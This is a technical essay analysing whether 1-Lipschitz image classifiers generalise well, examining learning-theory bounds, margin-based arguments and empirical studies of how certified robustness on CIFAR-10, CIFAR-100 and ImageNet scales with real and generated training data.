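Some researchers expect 1-Lipschitz networks to generalise unusually well, even though these networks can memorise random labels. Béthune and colleagues describe 1-Lipschitz networks as theoretically better grounded for classification than unconstrained ones. They also write that one of their bounds makes it possible to train "enormous" 1-Lipschitz networks "without risking overfitting". Later in the paper, they add that the margin must be chosen appropriately.

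The argument rests on theorems about all functions that satisfy the Lipschitz bound, whatever network computes them. The practical value of these theorems depends on how many training images they require before they limit the error of a real classifier.

### Training loss converges to test loss

Béthune and colleagues show in their Proposition 4 that, for a fixed Lipschitz constant L, as the number n of random training examples grows, the lowest average loss that an L-Lipschitz function can reach on them converges to the lowest expected loss that such a function can reach on new examples. The result assumes that the inputs are bounded and that the loss is itself a Lipschitz function of the score, such as cross-entropy or the hinge loss.

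The difference between these two minima is at most the largest gap between training loss and expected loss over all the functions. For a single function chosen in advance, this gap vanishes as the training set grows, by the law of large numbers. There are infinitely many L-Lipschitz functions, but those with very large scores have too high a loss to matter. A finite list of functions approximates the rest as closely as we like, because a function with limited slope cannot change much between nearby inputs. The law of large numbers applies to the whole list at once, so the largest gap vanishes too. Because the proof bounds the largest gap, it also covers networks that have not reached the minimum.

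Networks with neither a Lipschitz constraint nor a limit on size have no guarantee of generalising. Béthune and colleagues prove that for any training set, some unconstrained network has almost no training loss and an arbitrarily high expected loss. They acknowledge that this result is less relevant when the architecture has a fixed size, as it does in most experiments.

The theorem also does not cover accuracy, because the error rate is not a Lipschitz function of the score. Even a tiny change in the score flips the prediction if the score crosses zero. Béthune and colleagues note that without a required margin, training error need not converge to test error, however much data there is.

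### How fast the gap shrinks

The theorem gives no rate of convergence, but von Luxburg and Bousquet had already derived one in *Distance-Based Classification with Lipschitz Functions* (2004). They draw two random samples of n inputs each and look for the 1-Lipschitz function whose average differs most between the samples. If each input in one sample is paired with a different input in the other, the function's values within a pair differ by at most the distance between the two inputs. The averages therefore differ by at most the mean distance within pairs, for the pairing that makes this mean smallest. By the same duality that produced the Wasserstein classifier, some 1-Lipschitz function attains this bound.

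For inputs in a d-dimensional unit cube, with d at least 3, the mean distance shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/d), and von Luxburg and Bousquet state that this rate cannot be improved. Halving the distance therefore takes 2^d times as much data. This factor is about 10⁹²⁵ for d = 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR image, and about 270 million for d = 28, Prach and Lampert's estimate of CIFAR-10's effective dimension.

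Even with 50,000 training images, a 1-Lipschitz function can take very different values on training images and new ones. One example is the distance from an image to the nearest training image, which is zero on every training image. Prach and Lampert's estimates imply that this distance averages about 9 on new CIFAR-10 images, whereas a certificate at radius 36/255 requires a margin of only 0.2.

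Smaller sets of functions can have much better rates. Von Luxburg and Bousquet consider weighted sums of distances to chosen points, with a limit on the total weight. Their measure of complexity for this set shrinks as 1/√n in any dimension. They recommend such restrictions because a search over all Lipschitz functions might overfit.

One of their results shows why. Let d(x, X₊) and d(x, X₋) be the distances from x to the nearest positive and the nearest negative training example. The function

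f(x) = ½·[d(x, X₋) − d(x, X₊)]

is 1-Lipschitz, and no other 1-Lipschitz function has a larger smallest margin on the training set. But its sign is just the label of the nearest training example. A classifier with the best possible worst-case margin can therefore be a nearest-neighbour rule on raw pixels, which is a poor way to recognise photographs.

### How many labellings a margin rules out

The remark about enormous networks comes from Proposition 6, which bounds the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that a set of classifiers can label in every possible way. In standard theory, the gap between training and test error is at most roughly √(VC/n), where n is the number of training examples, so the bound is informative only if n is well above the VC dimension.

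In Béthune and colleagues' version, the classifier answers +1 if f(x) ≥ m, answers −1 if f(x) ≤ −m, and abstains otherwise. Two inputs with opposite answers have scores at least 2m apart, so the inputs must also be at least 2m apart because f is 1-Lipschitz. The classifiers can therefore label a set of inputs in every possible way exactly when balls of radius m around the inputs do not overlap. Only finitely many such balls fit in a bounded region, so the VC dimension is finite. This argument does not depend on the architecture, which is the basis for the claim that networks can be as large as one likes.

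For a region of volume V in d dimensions, with v the volume of the unit ball, the proposition gives

(1/m)^d · V/v ≤ VC dimension ≤ (3/m)^d · V/v.

The lower limit is too high in general, because it assumes a spacing of m between inputs when they must be at least 2m apart. A valid limit comes from adding inputs at least 2m apart until no more fit. Every point of the region is then within 2m of one of these inputs, so balls of radius 2m centred on them cover the region. Covering it takes at least (1/(2m))^d · V/v balls, so there are at least that many inputs.

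For CIFAR images, d = 3,072, V = 1 and v is about 10⁻³⁴⁶⁶. With m = 36/255, the corrected lower limit has 5,153 digits and the upper limit has 7,544. A simpler argument gives 2³⁰⁷², a number with 925 digits. There are that many images whose colour values are all 0 or 1, and any two of them are at least 1 apart, well above the required 0.28, so a 1-Lipschitz function can label them in every possible way with the required margin. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee against overfitting with 50,000 training images.

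A larger margin does not make the bound useful. If we pick 50,000 of these images at random, every pair will almost certainly be more than 36 apart, so the VC dimension is at least 50,000 even at m = 18. Two real CIFAR-10 images are typically only about 20 apart, which limits their average margin to about 10.

The bound might improve if it counted only images that could plausibly occur. *Efficient Classification for Metric Data* (2013) proves that the fat-shattering dimension, a counterpart of the VC dimension for margins, is at most

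(L · diameter / margin)^k,

where k is the doubling dimension of the data. In a set with doubling dimension k, 2^k balls of half the radius are enough to cover any ball. Even with a diameter of only 20, the base is about 142 for L = 1 and a margin of 36/255. If k were 28, the limit would be about 10⁶⁰. It falls below 50,000 only if k is about 2. *Adaptive Metric Dimensionality Reduction* (2013) derives related bounds from the number of functions needed to approximate all the Lipschitz functions, and describes its estimate of that number as essentially tight. A sharper count is therefore unlikely to help much.

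The bound in Béthune and colleagues' Proposition 7 does depend on the architecture. The VC dimension of a network with W MaxMin neurons is at most a constant times (d + 1)·2^W. The proof counts the regions on which the network is linear, and each pair of neurons can double that number. For the network with 2,048 hidden neurons that memorised random labels, the bound is roughly 10⁶²⁰.

They expect a better bound is possible. One way to get it is to rewrite each MaxMin operation with a few ReLU units, so that known bounds for ReLU networks apply. These bounds grow roughly with the number of parameters times the depth. But that network has 4.3 million parameters, so the bound would still be far above 50,000.

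### Bounds that use margins and spectral norms

In Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, the starting point is that counting labellings is "doomed" as an explanation if the networks can produce every labelling. Their alternative measures how large a network's margins are compared with its weights. For a margin γ and n training examples, their theorem has the form

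test error ≤ share of training examples with margin at most γ + C·‖X‖·R·ln(w)/(γ·n) + a small term.

Here C stands for constants and further logarithms, w is the largest layer width and ‖X‖ is the square root of the summed squared lengths of the training inputs. The spectral complexity R is the product of the layers' spectral norms times a correction factor,

(Σᵢ (‖Aᵢ − Mᵢ‖ / σᵢ)^(2/3))^(3/2),

where Aᵢ is the weight matrix of layer i, σᵢ is its spectral norm and Mᵢ is a reference matrix chosen before training. In this formula, ‖Aᵢ − Mᵢ‖ is the sum of the lengths of the matrix's rows. The reference can be zero, or the identity for a residual network.

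Orthogonal layers make the product of norms exactly 1, but they do not remove the correction factor. A square orthogonal matrix of width w has w rows of length 1, so with Mᵢ = 0, a network of k such layers has a correction factor of w·k^(3/2). For eight layers of width 3,072, this is about 70,000.

CIFAR-10 images have a length of nearly 30, so ‖X‖ is about 6,700 for the training set. At γ = 0.2, the complexity term is then about 47,000, even without the constants and logarithms. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative. Since ‖X‖ grows as √n, the term shrinks as 1/√n, far faster than the n^(−1/d) rate for all Lipschitz functions, but bringing it down to 1 would still take about 10¹⁴ images. Layers close to their reference matrices would reduce the correction factor, but it would have to fall by a factor of tens of thousands to have the same effect.

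A bound that shrinks as 1/√n must depend on network size. If it depended only on L, the margin and the length of the inputs, it would apply to GroupSort networks of any size. These networks can approximate every single-output 1-Lipschitz function, so the bound would contradict the slower rate for those functions. The complexity bound of Lai and colleagues has no size factor, but it doesn't shrink as n grows. It equals the value a network would reach if it could match every random sign as strongly as its Lipschitz bound allows.

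The random-label results lead to a similar conclusion without these formulas. One network had a 99% error on test images, although only 9% of its training images lacked a certificate at 36/255. A margin bound can hold for this network only if its complexity term is at least 0.9. If that term depends only on the architecture, L, the margin and the training images, it has the same value when the labels are correct, so no bound of this kind could guarantee that the same architecture generalises well from 50,000 images at that margin.

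### Margins as predictors of the gap

A bound can still rank networks correctly when its numerical value is useless. Bartlett and colleagues tested this by training AlexNet without regularisation on CIFAR-10, with true and with random labels. The raw margins looked similar, but after division by the spectral complexity, the margins for the true labels were clearly larger. Normalised margins were larger still on MNIST, which is easier, while those on CIFAR-100 were about as small as those on CIFAR-10 with random labels.

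Bartlett and colleagues also found that the product of the spectral norms kept growing during training after the gap between training and test error had levelled off, but that dividing this product by the margin removed the growth. In the abstract for their conference presentation, they describe normalised margins as "strongly predictive" of generalisation.

These comparisons are correlations, and harder tasks could produce both small margins and large gaps. In *Investigating Generalization by Controlling Normalized Margin* (2022), Farhang, Bernstein and colleagues therefore set the margins directly. They scaled all inputs to the same length and trained with a squared error that pulled every margin towards a chosen target. In some runs they also fixed the size of the weights after each step.

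They first trained fully connected networks on 1,000 MNIST images without fixing the weights. The network with true labels had a target margin of 1, and the one with random labels had a target of 10. As in the earlier study, the true-label network had the larger normalised margins, and its test accuracy was 81%, compared with 8.3% for the random-label network. They then fixed the weights and raised the random-label target to 100. The random-label network now had the larger normalised margins, but its test accuracy was only 10%, while the true-label network's was still 81%.

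In another experiment, Farhang and colleagues trained pairs of networks to have nearly the same normalised margins on the same 500 images. One network in each pair was also trained to fit 1,000 randomly labelled images, and that network did significantly worse on the test set. For this comparison, the researchers divided the margins by the overall size of the weights instead of the spectral complexity.

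When Farhang and colleagues varied the target margin in standard training, however, test performance closely followed the normalised margin. Averaging the predictions of many networks with small margins reduced test error, which suggests that part of each network's error was random variation. Normalised margins can therefore help in comparing networks trained in the same way on correct labels, but a large margin on the training set does not ensure good generalisation.

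### The rescaling objection

The main objection to the strong claims is that the 1-Lipschitz constraint alone cannot guarantee accuracy on new data. This follows from Béthune and colleagues' own argument that dividing a network by its Lipschitz constant leaves every prediction unchanged, which means the test error is unchanged too. A badly overfitted network can therefore be made 1-Lipschitz and remain just as overfitted.

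Suppose a two-class network has L = 1,000 and gives every image a score of +10 or −10. It labels all the training images correctly but only 60% of the test images. Dividing the scores by 1,000 reduces them to ±0.01. At s = 1, the cross-entropy is then 0.688 on a correctly classified image and 0.698 on a misclassified one. The average loss is 0.688 on the training set and 0.692 on the test set, a gap of 0.004, while the gap in accuracy is still 40 percentage points. A network can therefore overfit severely and still have the small gap in loss that Proposition 4 eventually guarantees.

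Requiring a margin of m = 36/255 rules out this example, because the rescaled network then abstains on every image and no longer counts as accurate on the training set. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) makes a similar point: without a Lipschitz constraint, enlarging a network's weights can make every margin arbitrarily large, so a valid bound has to compare the margins with the size of the weights. In a 1-Lipschitz network, the Lipschitz constant fixes the scale for this comparison, but the guarantee can improve only if the margins are large on most of the training examples.

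### Fixing the loss scale as well

The best reply to the objection is that training fixes both L and the logit scale s. The rescaled network above is 1-Lipschitz, but its loss of 0.688 is barely below the 0.693 of random guessing. Training at s = 1 would favour any function with wider margins, even if it misclassified a few examples.

Béthune and colleagues illustrate this with a toy problem in which each class consists of two clusters, one holding 90% of the examples and the other 10%. The network fits both clusters at a high scale, but at a low scale it fits only the large one and treats the small one as noise. A low scale would therefore help a network avoid fitting mislabelled images, though it also keeps the network from fitting rare examples that are labelled correctly.

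With s fixed, the loss also bounds the test error. A misclassified example has a two-class cross-entropy of at least ln 2 ≈ 0.693, so the test error is at most the test loss divided by 0.693. A low training loss and a small gap between training and test loss would therefore guarantee a low test error. Cross-entropy changes by at most s per unit of score, so this gap is at most proportional to s·L. This is consistent with the CIFAR-10 sweep, where the gap between training and validation accuracy was wider at large scales.

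The reply is sound in principle, but it gives no useful guarantee for 50,000 images. On a two-class version of CIFAR-10, a 1-Lipschitz function could be zero except for a cone-shaped bump around each training image, pointing up or down depending on the label. Each bump has slope 1 and radius 4.5, half the typical distance to the nearest neighbour. Some images have closer neighbours and would need smaller bumps, but a typical image would score 4.5 in favour of its true label if it is in the training set and 0 if it is new. The table gives the resulting losses.

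| Logit scale s | Training loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.011 | 0.693 |
| 0.25 | 0.281 | 0.693 |
| 0.01 | 0.671 | 0.693 |

This function is 1-Lipschitz and has learned nothing except the training images. At s = 1 its training loss is nearly zero, while its test loss equals that of guessing. The gap between the two losses becomes small only when s is around 0.01. At that scale no 1-Lipschitz function can have a training loss below about 0.64 on balanced classes, because the average score cannot exceed about 10. A test loss of 0.64 would guarantee only that the error is at most 93%.

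Béthune and colleagues' network had a small gap between training and validation accuracy at s = 0.25, even though the constraint still permits this kind of memorisation at that scale. The choice of s clearly affected the gap, but the Lipschitz bound and the scale cannot explain it by themselves. The convolutional architecture, the optimiser and the low learning rate must also have kept training from producing a function like the one in the table.

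## How accuracy and certified accuracy depend on the amount of data

The bounds from learning theory are too loose to predict how a 1-Lipschitz network will perform with 50,000 or a million training images, so researchers have to measure the effect of more data directly. Prach and Lampert measured it on three image datasets. They also proved that for some problems, learning a robust classifier takes far more data than learning an accurate one, even though both exist.

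### The No Free Robustness theorem

The proof constructs a family of two-class problems for any training-set size n. Each input has d = ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 7 coordinates. The first d − 1 are +1 or −1 at random, so they specify a corner of a hypercube. An arbitrary function φ gives every corner a label of +1 or −1, and the last coordinate is that label multiplied by a tiny number δ.

An accurate classifier is trivial to learn, because the sign of the last coordinate is always the label. A robust classifier also exists. It rounds the large coordinates to the nearest corner and looks up the value of φ there, so no perturbation shorter than 1 can change its answer. But every learning algorithm has a robust accuracy below 51% on average over all the functions φ.

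Suppose an attacker sets the last coordinate to zero, which moves the input by only δ. The classifier must then predict φ at that corner. It may have memorised the label if the corner was in the training set, but for any other corner, both labels are equally likely given the training set. The training set contains at most n of the 2^(d−1) corners, or 1 in 64, so the average error under this attack is at least ½ × 63/64 ≈ 49.2%.

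With 50,000 examples, d is 23 and there are about 4.2 million corners. Adding a coordinate doubles the number of corners, which cancels the benefit of doubling the training set.

The corners are at least 2 apart, so some 1-Lipschitz function agrees with φ at every corner, with a score of +1 or −1, and certifies them all at a radius of 1. The difficulty is in learning φ, and it affects every training method, with or without a Lipschitz constraint.

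The theorem averages over all possible labellings of the corners, and nearly all of them have no pattern. If φ depended on just one of the large coordinates, a learner looking for simple rules would need only a few examples. The labels of photographs do have patterns, so the theorem proves that robust learning can require exponentially more data, but not that it does so for photographs. Prach and Lampert also discuss an earlier example by Schmidt and colleagues, in which the data come from Gaussian distributions and the extra data needed grows only as roughly the square root of the dimension.

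Prach and Lampert also prove that a number of training examples exponential in the input dimension d is enough for robust classification. Suppose all inputs lie in [0, 1]^d and some classifier withstands any change of up to δ in every coordinate at once. Differently labelled inputs then differ by at least 2δ in some coordinate. With 37·⌈1/δ⌉^d training examples, the nearest-neighbour rule has a robust accuracy of at least 99% against changes of up to δ/2 per coordinate, because almost every new input is close to a training example. If the separation of 0.212 that Yang and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 held for all such images, this number of examples would have 3,074 digits. The result therefore has no practical use for images, but it shows that the problem is always solvable in principle.

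### Certified accuracy and training-set size

Prach and Lampert trained 1-Lipschitz networks on random subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. When they divided the size of the training set by k, they multiplied the number of epochs by k, so every network trained for the same number of steps. Béthune and colleagues also compared dataset sizes, but their training was shorter on smaller sets.

On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at 36/255 rose by about 5 percentage points with each doubling of the training set, a figure that Brau and colleagues repeat in their tutorial. This rate roughly describes the middle of the curve. On CIFAR-100 the curve is almost flat for small training sets, and on MNIST it levels off near 100%. Extrapolating the CIFAR-10 rate from 62% at 50,000 images gives chance level at about 40 images and 90% at about 2.4 million, though 2.4 million is probably too low if the curve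 levels off as it does on MNIST. Training for longer on the same images also helped, but much less, and the gains faded.

Given enough training, convolutional and fully connected 1-Lipschitz networks performed very similarly. Convolution usually gives image classifiers a large advantage because it applies the same pattern detectors everywhere in the image. Prach and Lampert conclude that building this into the network is not very helpful for robust classification. The network therefore has to learn more from the data.

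They do not know why the gain is roughly logarithmic, but they suggest two explanations. If each prediction depends on a fixed number of nearby training examples, the n-th example added has a probability proportional to 1/n of being one of them, and the sum of these probabilities grows roughly as ln n. Alternatively, accuracy may improve steadily as the nearest training image gets closer. With their estimate of 28 for the effective dimension of CIFAR-10, each doubling of the data brings the nearest image only about 2.4% closer.

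Measured distances on CIFAR-10 fit the second explanation. Prach and Lampert also found that 1-Lipschitz networks did better on average on test images with a close neighbour, at least when they measured closeness by angle. But images with close neighbours may simply be typical ones that are easy to classify.

### Directions too small for a robust classifier

The theorem depends on a tiny coordinate that reveals the label. Prach and Lampert looked for something similar in CIFAR-10 using principal components. These are perpendicular directions in the space of images, ordered by how much the images vary along them. They projected the images onto some of the 3,072 components, then trained an ordinary network and a 1-Lipschitz network on these projections. The table gives percentages, with certified accuracy at 36/255.

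| Components kept | Share of variance | Ordinary network, clean test accuracy | 1-Lipschitz, certified on training set | 1-Lipschitz, certified on test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 72 | 43 | 64 | 31 |
| 1–512 | 98 | 91 | 89 | 61 |
| 513–3,072 | 2 | 85 | 9 | 9 |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74 | 86 | 65 | 35 |
| All | 100 | 94 | 93 | 62 |

Components 513 to 3,072 hold only 2% of the variance, but an ordinary network using only these components labeled 85% of test images correctly. The 1-Lipschitz network did no better than chance on them. An ordinary network reached 39% test accuracy even with only the last 1,024 components, which hold 0.02% of the variance.

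Much of the difference arises because the images vary so little along these directions. CIFAR-10 images are at a distance of about 14 from the average image, so 2% of the variance spread over 2,560 directions leaves a standard deviation of about 0.04 in each. A perturbation of 36/255 is more than three times as large. Unlike an ordinary network, a 1-Lipschitz network cannot amplify such small differences.

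This does not rule out a robust classifier that uses these components. Two images are still typically about 3 apart after the projection, and a classifier could combine many directions. Prach and Lampert also kept their usual training setup, although the projection makes typical distances about seven times smaller. This has the same effect as dividing the logit scale by seven, so part of the failure may come from the loss.

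Keeping components 1–16 and 513–3,072 gives the closest match to the theorem. The large components allow the 1-Lipschitz network to certify many training images but few test images. Adding the small ones raises the ordinary network's accuracy from 43% to 86%, but raises certified test accuracy by only 4 points.

Complete images are a less extreme case. Components 1–512 alone give a certified test accuracy of 61%, almost as high as with all the components. The large directions in real images, unlike the large coordinates in the theorem, therefore contain much information that generalises robustly.

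### What generated images add

Researchers cannot easily collect more CIFAR-10 photographs, so they add images from diffusion models, a type of image generator. *On the Scalability of Certified Adversarial Robustness with Generated Data* (Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues, 2024) varied the number of generated images from 50,000 to 10 million. Every training epoch was the same size, with 70% generated and 30% real images. The table gives certified accuracy (%) at 36/255 for the largest versions of two Lipschitz-bounded networks. GloroNet is the paper's name for LiResNet trained with the GloRo method.

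| Network and dataset | Real images only | 1 million added | 5 million added | 10 million added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOT, CIFAR-10 | 64.4 | 68.9 | 69.1 | 69.0 |
| GloroNet, CIFAR-10 | 65.2 | 68.1 | 68.1 | 68.1 |
| LOT, CIFAR-100 | 32.9 | 36.5 | 36.6 | 36.2 |
| GloroNet, CIFAR-100 | 36.4 | 38.5 | 38.7 | 38.9 |

The first million generated images add between 2 and 5 points, and the next nine million add almost nothing. Altstidl and colleagues ran each setting once and estimate that small changes, such as a different random seed, can shift certified accuracy by 0.5 to 1 point, so the differences beyond one million images are within the noise. Brau and colleagues cite this study as showing that certified accuracy improves monotonically with the number of generated images, but its results do not support that beyond one million.

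Generated images also add far fewer points than the rule of 5 points per doubling predicts. Going from 50,000 images to 1.05 million is 4.4 doublings, which would add about 22 points by that rule. One likely reason is that the diffusion model learned from the same 50,000 photographs, so its images are not equivalent to a million new photographs.

Training the LOT network for 600 epochs instead of 200 raised its best certified accuracy from 67.6% to 69.1% with generated images, but left it at about 64.5% without them. The plateau therefore applies to particular networks and training lengths, and may not be a limit on how much the images can improve accuracy.

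Altstidl and colleagues suggest that the plateau may follow from Béthune and colleagues' theorem that training loss converges to test loss as the amount of data goes to infinity. But the known convergence rates for all 1-Lipschitz functions are far too slow to explain convergence at a million images.

Randomized smoothing gives more direct evidence about the cause. Prach and Lampert smoothed an ordinary network by adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1/8, and estimated its robust accuracy from 1,000 noisy copies of each image. With up to a million generated images, the estimated accuracy kept improving at a good rate, while the gains of 1-Lipschitz networks of fixed size eventually shrank. The extra images still contained useful information, so the slowdown probably came from the size or training of the 1-Lipschitz networks. The smoothing results are estimates, not guarantees,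 so only the trends are comparable.

Hu and colleagues varied the mixture of real and generated images for CHORD LiResNet.

| Training images | CIFAR-10, certified at 36/255 (%) | CIFAR-100, certified at 36/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 69.2 | 39.0 |
| Generated only | 75.4 | 47.6 |
| One real to one generated | 76.5 | 48.5 |
| One real to three generated | 78.1 | 50.1 |

The network did better with only generated images than with only real ones, and Altstidl and colleagues found the same for the two networks they tested this way. Hu and colleagues' explanation is that generated images are easier to classify. This may be part of the reason, but it would not by itself explain why a larger number of distinct images, up to about a million, still helped when Altstidl and colleagues kept the proportion of generated images at 70%.

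Hu and colleagues also removed the generated images to which a classifier assigned the lowest confidence. The classifier was trained on 940 million other images, so some of the gain could come from outside data. In their comparison, however, this filtering added only 0.3 to 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 and just over a point on CIFAR-100.

### Larger networks with more data

If network size causes the plateau, larger networks should gain more from generated images. The CIFAR-10 results in *LipNeXt*, by Hu and colleagues, fit this prediction. Accuracies are percentages.

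| Parameters | Generated images | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 million | No | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| 256 million | No | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| 256 million | Yes | 88.2 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 54.9 |
| 512 million | Yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

Without generated images, the larger network had higher clean accuracy but lower certified accuracy at 108/255. When Hu and colleagues enlarged it further, clean accuracy kept rising and certified accuracy fell, which they attribute to overfitting on a small dataset. With generated images, doubling the network improved all four figures. The clean accuracy of 92.7% is about one percentage point below that of Prach and Lampert's ordinary network, although that network was trained without generated images.

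More data also helps most at large radii. For the network with 256 million parameters, generated images added 3.2 points to clean accuracy, 6.0 points to certified accuracy at 36/255 and 11.6 points at 108/255. In the BRONet results of Lai and colleagues, the gains were 5.6 points in clean accuracy and 12.0 points in certified accuracy at 108/255.

On 400 ImageNet classes, or roughly half a million photographs with no generated images added, widening a 32-layer LipNeXt network from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised clean accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7%. Certified accuracy rose from 22.9% to 30.0% at a radius of 1, which is more than twice 108/255. ImageNet's images are also larger and further apart, so the amount of data may not be the only reason both accuracies improved.

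*An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025) likewise argues that robust training needs larger networks and about ten times more data than researchers currently use. Networks without a Lipschitz constraint also need a lot of data. According to Brau and colleagues, the best adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network used 300 million generated images to reach 74% accuracy under attack. The scaling law from the same work predicts that this accuracy levels off at about 90%, and that reaching that level would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as that network used.

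### Measuring the generalisation gap

Whether these results support the claim that 1-Lipschitz networks generalise unusually well depends on the measure. On complete CIFAR-10 images, Prach and Lampert's 1-Lipschitz network has a generalisation gap of 31 points in certified accuracy, while their ordinary network has a gap of 6 points in clean accuracy.

A network can have the same clean accuracy on the training and test sets but an almost total gap in certified accuracy. One such network, for the hypercube problem with 50,000 training examples, has a cone-shaped bump of height 1 and radius 1 at each training example, pointing up or down according to its label. The network adds the last coordinate to the bumps and halves the sum. It is 1-Lipschitz and labels every training and test example correctly. It certifies every training example at a radius of 0.5, but on the test set it certifies at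 that radius only the corners that appear in the training set, which are at most 1.2% of all corners.

Altstidl and colleagues measured the gap between training and test clean accuracy. Enough generated images mostly eliminated it, and networks whose gap shrank more tended to gain more certified accuracy. Removing dropout from SortNet, a network designed to withstand small changes to every pixel at once, widened the gap from 4 to 13 points. With real images only, it also lowered certified accuracy from 39.7% to 37.4%. With generated images, the version without dropout reached 41.7%, slightly more than the version with dropout, because the extra data reduced the overfitting that had limited it.

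The clean-accuracy figures do not show whether the gap in certified accuracy also closed. For the best LOT network, most of the improvement in certified accuracy came from labelling more images correctly. Generated images raised its clean accuracy from 77.2% to 81.4%, while the share of correct predictions with a certificate at 36/255 rose only from 84% to 85%.

A small gap can also mean that a network has learned little. On components 513 to 3,072, the 1-Lipschitz network certified 9% of the training images and 9% of the test images, so it had no gap and was no better than guessing. The networks that Béthune and colleagues trained at small logit scales have small gaps for a similar reason.

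The LOT network is a less extreme case. If its training accuracy was close to its test accuracy of 81%, it also misclassified almost a fifth of the images in its training mixture. With a million generated images, a network of this size can underfit, and a larger network or longer training then helps more than adding images.
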